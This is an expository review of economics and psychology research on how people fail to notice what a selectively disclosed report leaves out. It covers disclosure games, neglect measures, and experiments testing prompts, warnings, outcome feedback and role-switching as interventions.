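# Teaching people to notice what a report leaves out: prompts, feedback, training, checklists and required formats

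## When silence is bad news, and why people miss it

Much of what people know about a company, a job applicant or a medicine comes from a report that someone else put together. Even if every statement in the report is true, it can still mislead readers because its author chose what to include. For example, a university might advertise only the rankings in which it did well. Readers often treat such selected information as complete, or at least as a fair sample. Interventions meant to correct that habit include prompts that point to the gap, feedback on past judgments, training, incentives, checklists, and report formats that leave a visible blank where an item is missing. They matter to investors, auditors and shoppers, and also to people who check the work of AI systems, who may have little to go on beyond the system's own account of what it did.

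Economists study a simplified version of this problem, called verifiable disclosure. A sender has a piece of information and decides whether to show it to a receiver, who must judge the truth from whatever the sender shows. The sender can stay silent but cannot lie, roughly like a firm under truth-in-advertising laws.

### The disclosure game and unraveling

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, turned this into a laboratory guessing game. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. The sender either reports the number or skips, which leaves the message area on the receiver's screen blank. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more the closer the guess is. The sender earns more the higher the guess, whatever the number was. Both players know these rules.

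Suppose every sender stays silent. The receiver's best guess is then the average of the five numbers, 3, so senders holding 4 or 5 would do better by disclosing. Once they disclose, silence can come only from a sender holding 1, 2 or 3. Those numbers average 2, so the sender holding 3 discloses as well. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the sender holding 2 also discloses. Only the sender holding 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing, so a receiver who sees a blank should guess 1.

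Economists call this argument unraveling, and Jin and colleagues trace it to papers that Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom published between 1978 and 1981. It also works with more than five numbers. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* applies it to students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 disclose, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 wants to disclose too. The average of those still silent then falls to 2.45, and the process continues down to the bottom of the scale.

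If the argument held in practice, markets would need no disclosure laws, because firms would reveal everything except the very worst and buyers would infer the worst from silence. But it holds only if several conditions are met together. Every sender must have the information, and disclosing it must cost little. There must also be a worst possible case for the receiver to assume. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, proved that full disclosure breaks down when the scale has no bottom and senders always want a higher guess than the truth warrants, because whatever the receiver guesses after silence, some senders will have a true value low enough that they gain by staying silent. Finally, the receiver must work out what silence implies. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a strategically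 sophisticated receiver who is well informed about the relevant variables and the sender's interests may get the full story without competition among senders. If the receiver is unsophisticated or poorly informed, even competition is not generally enough.

Unraveling was only partial in the laboratory. Jin and colleagues found that, across 7,290 pairings, senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11%. Disclosure was free, and every sender had a number to report. Hiding a 2 was a good strategy because receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent.

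### When silence is not the worst news

Outside that game, a sender may have nothing to show. Hummel and colleagues give the example of a manager who may or may not know yet whether a product in development is commercially viable. Investors cannot tell whether the manager knows, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. The model that economists took from his paper depends on this uncertainty about whether the manager has any news.

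The same numbers from 1 to 5 show how much it changes. Let the sender have no evidence half the time, and let the receiver have no way to tell that case from a refusal. Suppose that senders holding 3, 4 or 5 disclose and senders holding 1 or 2 do not. Out of 100 plays, 50 are silent because there is nothing to report, and the numbers behind those silences average 3. Another 20 are silent because the sender is hiding a 1 or a 2, and those average 1.5. The right guess after silence is

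(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / (0.5 + 0.2) = (1.5 + 0.3) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57.

At that guess, nobody wants to change what they are doing. A sender holding 3 discloses because she gets 3 by disclosing and 2.57 by keeping quiet, while a sender holding 2 gets more by keeping quiet. Smith's general formula for the right guess is (pμ + (1 − p)Fm) / (p + (1 − p)F), where p is the chance that the sender has no evidence, μ is the average of all the numbers, F is the share of numbers that informed senders hide, and m is the average of those hidden numbers.

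The answer moves a long way with p. Repeating the calculation for other values gives:

| Senders without evidence | Numbers that informed senders hide | Right guess after silence | Silences that hide a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.71 | 64% |
| 25% | 1 and 2 | 2.18 | 55% |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.57 | 29% |
| 90% | 1 and 2 | 2.94 | 4% |

The receiver should doubt silence more, the more evidence the sender probably has. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proved this for evidence of any structure, including senders who hold many items and show a few. Receiver A expects more evidence than receiver B if, whenever one type of sender could pass for another by leaving things out, A gives higher odds than B does that the sender is the type with more evidence rather than the other. In the equilibrium that is best for the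 receiver, a sender facing A then gets a less favorable response after every message, whatever the receiver's preferences, and no other difference in beliefs guarantees this. His example from the courts is the "CSI effect", the finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. These jurors have a clearer idea of what the prosecutor could have presented.

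An entrepreneur shows an investor three five-star reviews. Suppose her product is mediocre and only one customer in five gives it five stars. If she has exactly three reviews, the chance that all three are five-star is 0.8%, so the investor should be impressed. If she has thirty to choose from, the chance that at least three are five-star is about 96%, so the investor learns almost nothing from the same three reviews.

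Disclosure costs are another reason for innocent or half-innocent silence. A firm may have to pay to verify a figure, or may help a competitor by publishing it. Suppose that in the number game a sender loses 0.75 points by disclosing, on the same scale as the receiver's guess. If the receiver guesses 1.5 after silence, a sender holding 2 would net 1.25 by disclosing and so stays silent, while a sender holding 3 would net 2.25 and discloses. Both 1 and 2 therefore stay hidden. If the loss is only 0.25, the sender holding 2 nets 1.75 by disclosing, which beats 1.5, and unraveling is complete. Even with a loss of 0.75, full disclosure can survive if receivers already guess 1 after every silence.

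*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) makes the point in general, calling the belief that costs imply withholding "common, but incorrect". It also combines the two reasons for silence by treating a sender without evidence as one whose disclosure cost is infinite. On this view, the receiver has to estimate how hard it would have been for this sender to disclose.

### Naive inference

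Working out 2.57 takes some effort, and many people do not try. Naive inference means judging as if the information shown were all the information there is, or a random sample of it. In the number game, a fully naive receiver who sees a blank guesses 3, the average before anyone made a choice, and ignores the sender's decision to skip.

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, formally modeled this mistake in a way that covers many situations besides disclosure. In their model, people correctly predict how often others will act in a given way, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. In one example, a seller offers a used car for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller, and only the seller knows which. A seller with the good car would not sell it at that price, so anyone willing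 to sell has the worthless one. A buyer who overlooks this values the car at $1,500, buys it and loses $1,000.

Eyster and Rabin measure the size of the mistake with a neglect parameter, χ, which is 0 for a person who fully corrects for selection and 1 for a person who ignores it. In the number game, the guess after silence becomes χ × 3 plus (1 − χ) times the right guess. Suppose χ = 0.5, every sender has evidence, and the senders holding 1 and 2 stay silent. The right guess is 1.5, but the half-naive receiver guesses 2.25, so the sender holding 2 benefits from hiding it. The receiver's naivety thus keeps information hidden that a better reasoner would have brought out. Eyster and Rabin reanalyzed experiments on auctions, trade, voting and disclosure, and with one exception every value of χ above 0 and below 0.6 fitted the data better than 0 did.

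An average χ can hide large differences between people, however. When Jin and colleagues estimated naivety for each receiver, most came out close to 0 or 1. An intervention that halves the average may have worked fully for half of the naive people and not at all for the others.

Naive receivers skip what psychologists and economists call contingent reasoning. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes it as thinking hypothetically about each value the sender might hold and the choice that goes with it. This is difficult because the useful information lies in events that did not happen. For example, a sender holding 5 would have spoken, but this sender stayed silent. People have trouble with this reasoning even when nobody is trying to mislead them, and many fail to account for signals they never saw.

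### Calibrated skepticism

Whether receivers should be more suspicious of silence depends on the setting. Compare two crude receivers, a trusting one who always guesses 3 after silence and a suspicious one who always guesses 1. When every sender has evidence and only the 1s stay silent, the trusting receiver's average squared error is 4 and the suspicious receiver's is 0. When half the senders have no evidence, the trusting receiver's error falls to 2.14, close to the 1.96 that the best guess of 2.57 would give. The suspicious receiver's error rises to 4.43, about twice the trusting receiver's.

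Calibrated skepticism means doubting a sender more when they are withholding something than when they are not. Measuring it requires both the share of actual omissions that the receiver catches and the share of harmless silences that the receiver wrongly treats as omissions (the false alarm rate). A receiver who suspects every silence scores 100% on both, and one who suspects none scores 0% on both, but neither is distinguishing omissions from harmless silences.

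Suppose a population contains two equally large groups of senders, and the senders' choices stay as they are in the table above. In one group 10% of senders lack evidence, and in the other 90% do. A receiver who knows which group each sender belongs to, and suspects silence only in the group where most have evidence, catches 82% of the omissions with a 10% false-alarm rate. She does better than both crude receivers because she knows which senders were likely to have evidence, which she could not have learned from general wariness.

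To tell whether an intervention helps people spot omissions or only makes them more suspicious, a study must count false alarms as well as catches. Suppose a warning raises the share of omissions that people catch from 30% to 60%. If false alarms also rise from 30% to 60%, the warning has made people more suspicious without teaching them where to look.

### Five steps from a gap to a judgment

The number game flatters the receiver, because it does part of the work for her. A blank appears on the screen, the instructions state that a blank means the sender chose to skip, and she knows that every sender wants a high guess. Someone reading an ordinary report has to supply all of that herself. She has to:

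1. Notice the gap. The entrepreneur's three reviews come with no empty space where the other twenty-seven should be.
2. See the gap as a choice, and ask whether the sender could have filled it. This is where the chance that the sender had no evidence comes in, and the cost of showing it.
3. Know or guess the selection rule, meaning the rule that decides which pieces of information the sender shows and which she withholds.
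4. Work out what is hidden, by running through the possible cases and asking what each would have looked like from the outside.
5. Act on the result: lower the estimate, ask for the missing item, or refuse to sign.

This division into stages comes from the game and is meant for comparing interventions. No experiment has established that people go through the stages in order. The division is useful because fixing a failure at one stage can leave a failure at another in place.

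In an experiment by Farina and Leccese, senders held two numbers instead of one, so a receiver might see one number beside a blank. The contrast should make the withholding obvious, and in theory a sender who shows one number and hides the other can only be hiding a 1. Senders expected receivers to catch on, and disclosed their 1s and 2s more often, 33.4% of the time against 16.5% in the game with one number. But receivers' guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3 in both versions. Receivers could see the blank and knew the sender had chosen to leave it, so their mistake was in guessing the sender's rule or in reasoning from it.

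Receivers can also be wrong about which news is withheld, because it is not always the worst. Hummel and colleagues show that a manager who cares only about a high share price will withhold extremely bad news and release moderately bad news. If the manager's interests are close to the investors', the pattern can reverse, so that the manager releases the extreme news and withholds the moderately bad news. A receiver who assumes that this second manager is hiding the worst news will look for the wrong thing.

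Each intervention helps with some of the five steps. A form with a fixed set of fields makes the gap visible, and if it also asks for a reason when a field is left empty, it helps readers tell "no evidence" from "would rather not say". Readers still have to work out what the blank implies. Training in contingent reasoning aims to teach that inference, but a trained reader can use it only after noticing that something is missing. Outcome feedback, in which people learn the truth after each judgment, could teach them to guess lower after silence without understanding why, and what they learned may stop working as soon as the selection rule changes.

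## Prompts that draw attention to missing information

The simplest intervention is a prompt, which can be a single sentence pointing out that something is missing or a layout that makes the gap stand out. A prompt does not give the reader the selection rule or the value of the hidden items, so it should help her more if she already knows more of this. Laboratory results fit this prediction. A one-line hint removed roughly half of the error among people who knew the selection rule, while a warning that some evidence was missing did almost nothing for people who did not know it.

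### A source that shows people what agrees with them

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested the hint at the University of Bonn, in a task modeled on news sources that mostly pass on what their audience already believes. A computer draws six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the subject has to estimate their average. She first sees one of the six, picked at random, and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. Enke advised subjects to follow the number they saw, and 93% of first guesses followed it.

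Next, the computer shows her every remaining number above 100 if she guessed high, or every remaining number below 100 if she guessed low. If there are fewer than three numbers on that side, it adds random ones from the other side until she has three. She then estimates the average and earns up to €18, with a penalty that grows with the square of her error.

Subjects read the rule and could not start until they had correctly answered questions about it, including one about which numbers the source would always show. So a subject who guessed high could work out that any number missing from her screen had to be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. After a low guess, the missing numbers had to be 110, 130 or 150, which average 130.

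A control group estimated the same averages, but wherever the computer withheld a number from the main group, it showed the control group a stand-in of 70 if the number was below 100 or 130 if it was above. A careful subject in the main group would infer the same values, so the two groups had the same information and differed only in how much of it was on the screen.

The control group's estimates followed the correct answers closely, while the main group's estimates moved toward the average of the visible numbers in all eight tasks. This error lowered the main group's expected earnings from the estimates to €6.33, compared with €10.32 in the control group.

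### Scoring neglect

In one of the eight tasks, a subject who guessed high saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two numbers were missing, and each was worth 70 on average. The correct estimate was therefore

(4 × 130 + 2 × 70) / 6 = 660 / 6 = 110.

A subject who forgot the two missing numbers would simply average the visible ones and answer 130. Enke places each answer between these two with a neglect parameter:

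neglect = (belief − correct belief) / (naive belief − correct belief).

An answer of 110 scores 0, 130 scores 1, and 120 scores (120 − 110) / (130 − 110) = 0.5. The scale is similar to Eyster and Rabin's χ, but rearranged so that the experimenter can calculate the score from a stated belief. In this task, the control group's mean answer was 109.8, which scores about 0, and the main group's was 119.4, which scores 0.47. Over all eight tasks, the main group scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group.

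The score is noisy for single answers. The two benchmarks are close together, so a typing error can produce an extreme score, and individual scores ranged from −21 to 12.7. Enke therefore reported medians, and capped or dropped extreme scores when averaging.

The average does not show the split between subjects, which was also true of the receivers that Jin and colleagues studied in the number game. For 60% of subjects, the score that fitted the most answers was 0 or 1. About half of the subjects were consistent enough across tasks to count as having a stable approach, and 87% of those were exactly correct or exactly naive. The others were inconsistent, but their scores averaged 0.35, so they were not just guessing around the right answer.

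### Out of sight or too hard

Enke considered two explanations. People may never think about the missing numbers, or they may think about them but fail to work out their values. A prompt should help a good deal with the first problem and very little with the second.

The difficulty of the arithmetic did not seem to be the main problem. When Enke asked subjects to suppose that ten draws had all come out above 100 and to estimate their average, almost 80% answered correctly. The question gave them the condition, so the result shows that they could do the arithmetic, but not that they would have thought to do it.

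He also ran a version without the selection, in which the computer drew eight numbers and showed four picked at random, so each of the four missing ones was worth 100 on average. If the visible numbers averaged 120, the correct estimate was (4 × 120 + 4 × 100) / 8 = 110. A subject could reach it without working out why numbers were missing, as long as she remembered that four were. Many subjects still answered with the average of the numbers they saw, and the distribution of neglect was statistically indistinguishable from that in the original task.

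This is a more basic failure than the one in the number game, where a naive receiver at least assumes the missing number is the average. Most of Enke's naive subjects do not seem to have assumed anything about the missing information.

Enke tested a hint that asked subjects to also "pay attention to those randomly drawn balls that are not shown to you". It appeared at the end of the instructions and on each decision screen. Enke assigned 72 people to see the hint and 75 to repeat the original task without it. Mean neglect was 0.50 without the hint and 0.30 with it, and median neglect was 0.50 without it and 0.10 with it. A hint of this kind also changed beliefs in an earlier set of experiments, in which the average came from fifteen draws instead of six.

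The hint added no information to the instructions, so its effect is good evidence that many subjects had not been thinking about the missing numbers. The median fell more than the mean, as we would expect if the hint led many people to use the right method and had no effect on others. Enke thinks the remaining neglect is a sign that some people also struggle with the logic of selection.

The hint probably worked better in the experiment than it would in ordinary reports, for two reasons. Subjects could take a hint from an experimenter as a clue about how to get the answer right, but a reader would not take a standard disclaimer that way. Subjects also saw the hint only a few times, in sessions of about fifty minutes, and nobody tested whether it would still work on someone reading her hundredth report.

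### Busy readers forget more

Enke's other treatments changed how hard the visible numbers were to process. In a hard version, half of the possible numbers were 70 and the rest were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. In an easy version, half were 70 and half were 130. After a high first guess, a missing number could only be a 70 in either version, so the correction was equally simple, but the visible numbers were harder to process in the hard version. In one task, the hard version showed 150, 104, 148 and 114, while the easy version showed 130 four times. Another version kept the hard set but drew only two numbers, so a subject in the same task saw only the 150.

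Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower in the easy and two-draw versions than in the hard one. The median subject in each simpler version showed no neglect, and average neglect was 0.13 and 0.22. Subjects in the hard version spent longer on the task but still forgot more.

This suggests that people have limited attention, and that working through what a report contains leaves less of it for thinking about what the report omits. If so, prompts would be most useful in long and technical reports. That is an extrapolation, because Enke tried the hint only with the original set of six numbers.

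Asking people to slow down looks like a weak substitute, because subjects who took longer neglected only slightly less. Even if the extra time caused the improvement, moving a fully naive answer to the correct one would take about four extra minutes per task, compared with the 48 seconds subjects spent on average. Practice with the true answers did not reduce neglect.

### Warning people without telling them the rule

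Outside the laboratory, readers seldom know how a source chose what to show. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) studied how a warning affects people in that position. Each subject had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability, and the rest blue. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls, returning each one before the next draw. It showed the subject every red ball but only one blue ball in ten. The subject then guessed the number of red balls in the urn and said how confident she was. At the end the experimenters picked one round at random and paid €10 if the guess in that round was right.

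The selection makes every urn look redder than it is. Over ten rounds, an urn with 40 red balls yields about 20 red draws and 30 blue ones, and the subject sees all 20 of the red but only about 3 of the blue. An urn with only 10 red balls yields about 5 red draws and 45 blue ones, of which she sees about 5 red and 4 or 5 blue. Someone who treats the visible balls as a representative sample will therefore tend to guess 60, whichever urn she has.

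The experimenters varied only the instructions. One group knew the exact rule. Another group knew that the computer drew five balls each round and showed only some of them, but not which. The last group knew only that between zero and five draws would appear each round. The results in López-Pérez and colleagues were:

| What subjects knew | Guesses of 60 red balls | Average guess in round 10 | Subjects who won the €10 |
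|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 36.6 | 54.8% |
| That some draws were missing | 53.1% | 51.0 | 46.8% |
| Neither | 56.6% | 49.8 | 38.7% |

The right answer was 60 for about a third of urns, and the average urn held 36.7 red balls. The guesses of the group that knew the rule came close to both figures. The warned group guessed 60 far too often, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the unwarned group.

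The warning did not make people less confident either. Average confidence was about the same in all three groups and rose over the rounds, even as evidence grew that the sample was not random. For example, the subject with 40 red balls had seen 20 red and 3 blue by the end. She knew that no urn contained more than 60 red balls, and even an urn with 60 would produce a random sample that lopsided only about once in 200 times. Statistics courses did not help. In the warned group, the subjects who did best on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers also took the visible sample at face value most consistently.

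López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people may well suspect the sample is biased, but without the rule they cannot turn that suspicion into a number, so they treat the sample as random. This would explain why a warning changed neither their guesses nor their confidence.

The researchers ran only one session per treatment, with 62 students in each, so they cannot separate the effect of the instructions from anything unusual about a session. A session would have to be very unusual to produce the gap between 31% and 53%, but a smaller oddity could explain the gap between 53.1% and 56.6%. The groups are also too small to rule out that a warning helps a little. The warned group did win the prize more often, though only by 29 people to 24.

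Older studies point the same way, according to summaries by López-Pérez and colleagues. In 1980, Hamill and colleagues showed people a single case of a welfare recipient. The case shifted attitudes toward welfare recipients as much when the researchers described it as highly atypical as when they described it as typical. Telling people that a case is atypical warns them without explaining what a typical case looks like.

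Consumer researchers use the term "omission neglect" for the failure to notice missing information, and fund companies have a reason to exploit it when they advertise. Koehler and Mercer reported in 2009 that companies advertise their better-performing mutual funds, and that both novice and expert investors respond as if the advertised funds were an unselected sample. Their preferred explanation is that people do not think about sampling unless something makes the selection process plain to them or reminds them of it. López-Pérez and colleagues describe an advertisement that promotes two successful funds. A reader who learns that the company runs 28 other funds will probably conclude that it picked its best. That fact helps her much more than a notice that past performance may be unrepresentative, because she then knows how many funds the company had to choose from.

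### Why the hint worked and the warning did not

The two experiments are consistent because their subjects lacked different things. Enke's subjects knew the rule and could do the sum, but many didn't think of the missing numbers. Once the hint drew their attention to those numbers, they could do the rest. The instructions told the warned group in the urn experiment that some draws would not appear, but the group didn't know the rule. When López-Pérez and colleagues gave subjects the rule, the bias in their guesses disappeared.

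Enke's main group also knew the rule, yet its mean neglect was about 0.5, while subjects who knew the rule for the urns showed no bias. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to the arithmetic. Their subjects saw every red ball and knew that there were five draws per round, so they only had to divide the number of red balls by the number of draws. Enke's subjects had to average up to six different values, some of them missing. The easy version of Enke's experiment supports this account, since median neglect was 0 when the arithmetic was simple. López-Pérez and colleagues also mention an investment experiment by Barron and colleagues in which people who knew the rule still ignored selection, so knowing the rule is not always enough.

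The comparison is indirect, however. The experiments used different tasks and measures in different countries, and Enke's hint appeared on the decision screen while the urn warning came in the instructions. Neither study varied both the hint and the rule. A direct test would give only some subjects the rule and show the hint to half of each group. If the explanation above is right, the hint would help only those who had the rule.

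A prompt writer can warn that "some results may be missing" or state that "the company ran thirty tests and is showing three that it chose". From the second version, readers learn how many tests there were and who picked the results, but it is much harder to write because the writer has to know those facts. When nobody knows how the selection worked, López-Pérez and colleagues suggest giving the overall frequency instead, for example by printing how common a type of crime is beside a story about one instance of it.

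Neither study can show whether prompts make people doubt the right things. In all eight of Enke's main tasks, the computer withheld one or two numbers, and these always counted against the subject's first guess. Every correction was therefore in the right direction, and subjects could not raise false alarms.

When information is missing by chance, suspicion can lead to larger errors than naivety, as it did in the number game. In Enke's version with random omissions, if the same four visible numbers average 120, the correct estimate is 110. A subject who forgets the missing numbers answers 120, which is 10 too high, while one who values each of them at 70 answers 95, which is 15 too low. Enke's hint asked people only to pay attention to the missing numbers, without saying they were low, so it may be safer than a prompt that accuses the sender. He did not test the hint in the version with random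 omissions, where a false alarm was possible.

### Putting the gap next to something disclosed

A prompt can be wordless. In the two-number game that Farina and Leccese ran at the University of Maryland, the prompt was the contrast between a disclosed number and the blank beside it. Senders disclosed low numbers about twice as often as in a game with one number. In more than a third of rounds, the sender revealed one number and hid the other, nearly always the lower one.

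The extra cue in the two-number game made receivers' guesses slightly worse. Their average guess about a hidden number, which Farina and Leccese describe as close to 3, was 2.25 in the one-number game and 2.58 in the two-number game. The true averages were about 1.8 and 1.9, so receivers guessed too high by around 0.5 and 0.7. In both games they still did better than fully naive receivers would have.

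The researchers also paid subjects for stating their beliefs accurately, which helps show where the failure arose. Senders expected a guess of 1.97 if they hid both numbers and 1.75 if they hid only one, so they thought that showing one number while hiding the other would make receivers warier. Receivers expected the hidden number to be 2.36 after complete silence and 2.44 after partial silence, a negligible difference. They also thought there was a sizeable chance that the hidden number was higher than the one shown, although a sender who wants high guesses has little reason to hide the higher number. Receivers seem to have judged the two numbers separately.

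The receiver can see that information is missing but has to work out the sender's rule for herself. In that respect she is more like the warned subjects in the urn experiment than Enke's subjects, and her result is similar to that of the warned subjects. The second guess also gave receivers more to do in each round, and Enke's results suggest that extra work can keep people from thinking about what is missing. Farina and Leccese did not test whether this explains their result.

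Senders disclosed more because they expected receivers to become more skeptical, which did not happen. Given how receivers actually guessed, senders would have done better to disclose fewer low numbers. A layout that exposes gaps might therefore improve reports by changing what writers disclose, even if readers do not reason any better. The experiment gave senders no feedback, so they never learned that they were wrong. Over a longer period, they might discover that hiding a low number still benefits them.

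### What a prompt takes attention away from

If attention is limited, a prompt that directs it to one item should take it from others. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, tested this with 590 people who each made 80 choices between two ways of earning a bonus. One option paid a sure amount plus a lottery, and the other paid the total value of six attributes (three kinds of coins and three colored boxes). Each attribute could change the payment by nearly the same amount, and nearly everyone could say at the end what each coin was worth, so a fully attentive person would react about equally to a 10-cent change in any attribute.

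Even before any prompt, people reacted between 25% and 89% less to changes in the other attributes than to changes of equal value in the attribute that affected their choices most.

Conlon then showed some participants a reminder about one attribute, such as the fact that 12 pennies add 12 cents. He told them beforehand that the computer picked the attribute at random and that it was no more likely than the rest to matter, and he checked that they understood this. The reminder still made their choices 69% more responsive to the attribute it described. The increase was 77% among people who already knew the value and so learned nothing from the reminder. Responsiveness to the other attributes fell by 10%. Summed over all of those attributes, the loss was 75% of the gain, so the reminder mostly shifted attention from some attributes to another and added little to the total.

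All of these attributes were on the screen, so Conlon's result is about neglect of visible information. If attention works as it did in his experiment, a prompt about a missing item should also pull readers away from the items a report does contain, though this is an inference. A reminder that a drug trial's report lacks data on patients who dropped out may reduce the reader's attention to the data that are there and to other omissions that nobody mentioned. Enke's hint avoided part of this problem by pointing to the missing numbers as a group. A prompt that names a particular omission is more useful than a general one if it names the right omission but riskier if it doesn't, and incomplete lists make this problem worse.

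The lottery in Conlon's experiment is closer to a missing item, because participants read about it in the instructions but the later decision screens did not mention it. On average they believed they had a 27% chance of winning, when the true chance was about 10%. In the last 20 choices, some of them saw a message giving the true odds. Although these odds were worse than participants had believed on average, the share choosing the option with the lottery rose by 5.1 percentage points. A message that mentioned the lottery without the odds raised it by 9.1 points.

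The bad news had the expected effect, a difference of about 4 points between the two messages, but mentioning a lottery that many participants had left out of the calculation had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Conlon concludes that people who are not attending to an attribute treat it as worth nothing instead of filling in the value they would expect. Enke found the same with missing numbers.

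So a prompt can push a judgment in the opposite direction from the facts it contains. In Conlon's case, an overrated benefit became more attractive once people remembered it. Similarly, if a leaflet omits a treatment's complication rate, a note saying the rate is lower than most people think could put off patients who had not been thinking about complications. A test of such a note would need to compare it with one that mentions complications without giving the rate, as Conlon did with the lottery, to separate what people learned from what they were reminded of.

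## Learning from outcomes, from playing the sender and from peers

A warning does little for a reader who does not know how the sender picks what to show. She might learn the sender's habits from experience, by hearing the truth after each judgment, choosing what to disclose herself, or discussing the report with another reader. Experimenters have tried all three in the number game and similar tasks. Hearing the truth helped a great deal in one experiment and not at all in another, and the other two methods had almost no effect.

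### The number game with the truth revealed

Jin and colleagues ran their number game for 45 rounds with 324 people, mostly undergraduates, who earned $26.60 on average. The computer paired them anonymously and reshuffled the pairs every round, so nobody could build a reputation. The researchers varied whether people kept one role and whether they got feedback:

- 114 people stayed senders or receivers for the whole session and got no feedback.
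- 120 people drew a new role at random every round and also got no feedback.
- 90 people drew a new role every round and then saw four facts: the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, what the receiver had guessed, and their own payoff.

How good a guess after silence was depends on which numbers the senders hid, and the disclosure rates make it possible to work this out. In the group with feedback, senders stayed silent 675 times. They hid a 1 on 374 of those occasions, a 2 on 202, a 3 on 61, a 4 on 17 and a 5 on 21. The average hidden number was therefore

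(374 × 1 + 202 × 2 + 61 × 3 + 17 × 4 + 21 × 5) / 675 = 1,134 / 675 = 1.68.

The same calculation for the other groups gives these results:

| Group | Average hidden number | Average guess after silence | Hidden number, last 15 rounds | Guess, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 1.734 | 2.243 | 1.590 | 2.180 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 1.802 | 2.283 | 1.670 | 2.088 |
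| Changing roles, feedback | 1.680 | 1.897 | 1.464 | 1.495 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high, and practice barely changed this. In the group with fixed roles, the error was 0.51 in the first 15 rounds and 0.59 in the last 15. With feedback, it fell from 0.30 to 0.03. The correct guess also changed for receivers with feedback, because senders disclosed more as the session went on and the average hidden number dropped from 1.90 to 1.46. On the neglect scale, where a fully naive guess scores 1, the averages for the last 15 rounds work out at 0.42 for fixed roles, 0.31 for changing roles without feedback, and 0.02 with feedback.

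Individual receivers still made mistakes, even though they were right on average. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback earned 6.2% less when the sender stayed silent than they would have with the best available guess. Without feedback, the shortfall was 11.8% when roles were fixed and 12.9% when they changed.

Jin and colleagues also estimated how naive the receivers' beliefs were, after allowing for people who guessed at random and people who guessed high out of fairness to the sender. They modeled each group's belief as a mix of the correct belief and a fully naive one. Because guesses came in half-point steps, many mixes predict the same guess, so the estimates are ranges. The naive share was between 4% and 58.6% in fixed roles without feedback, between 2.9% and 56.2% in changing roles without feedback, and between 0.1% and 14% with feedback. These ranges overlap, so they support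 an effect of feedback less strongly than the guesses do.

### What the feedback changed

Receivers seem to have corrected their errors one at a time. Jin and colleagues compared receivers whose last guess after silence had been too high with receivers whose last guess had been exactly right. With feedback, those who had guessed too high lowered their next guess by 0.58 more. Without feedback, the difference was still 0.19 in fixed roles and 0.32 in changing roles. Some of the drop must be chance, since a very high guess is nearly always too high and a more ordinary one usually follows it. Among people whose last guess had been 2, 2.5 or 3, the drop was 0.46 with feedback and less than 0.1 in the other groups.

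They found no matching rise after a guess that had been too low. Such guesses were less common, so the study may have been too small to detect a rise.

The feedback does not seem to have given people an accurate picture of senders' behavior. After round 45, the researchers asked everyone how often senders had disclosed each number. People who had received feedback thought senders disclosed a 2 about 32% of the time, but the true figure was 50%. This 18-point gap was no smaller than the gap of about 15 points in the groups without feedback. People were not paid for accuracy on this question, so some of the answers may have been careless. Still, these receivers had learned what to guess after a blank, but there is little sign that they had learned why senders left it.

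This matters if the game changes. Every blank in the experiment was the sender's choice, so a lower guess was nearly always better. Suppose a receiver who has learned to guess 1.5 moves to a game in which half the senders have no evidence. The right guess in the earlier example of such a game was 2.57, so her guess is 1.07 too low, while a fully naive receiver's guess of 3 is only 0.43 too high. She could learn the new answer from more feedback, but Jin and colleagues did not test whether people do this. Their experiment shows that feedback can make people more skeptical where skepticism is right, but it had no harmless silences, so it could not test whether feedback also makes people suspicious of those.

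### Playing the sender

Someone who has just hidden a 2 has first-hand evidence of what a blank can mean, so we might expect people who play both roles to become better receivers. In the groups with changing roles, each person had about a 94% chance of playing both roles by the fifth round.

Without feedback, changing roles made no statistically significant difference to guesses after silence, which averaged 2.283 among people who changed roles and 2.243 among people who did not. Jin and colleagues also ran the version with changing roles and no feedback on 212 people at New York University, who guessed 0.45 too high on average, close to the 0.48 in the main sessions.

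The same people did well as senders. In more than 85% of disclosure decisions in the main sessions, senders reported a number if it was higher than the guess they expected from receivers after silence, and hid it if it was lower. Their expectations were also close to the truth. People who changed roles without feedback expected receivers to guess 2.14 after silence, and the actual average was 2.28. So people in this group could predict that others would guess too high after a blank, but still guessed too high themselves as receivers.

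Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's job is harder than the sender's. A sender knows her number and only has to compare it with the one guess she expects, while a receiver has to reason case by case about every number the sender might hold. Playing the sender apparently gives little practice at that.

Changing roles may have helped people understand the rules. In rounds where the sender had disclosed the number, the estimated share of random guessing was 11.4% with fixed roles and 7.8% with changing roles. But people can understand the rules without knowing what silence implies.

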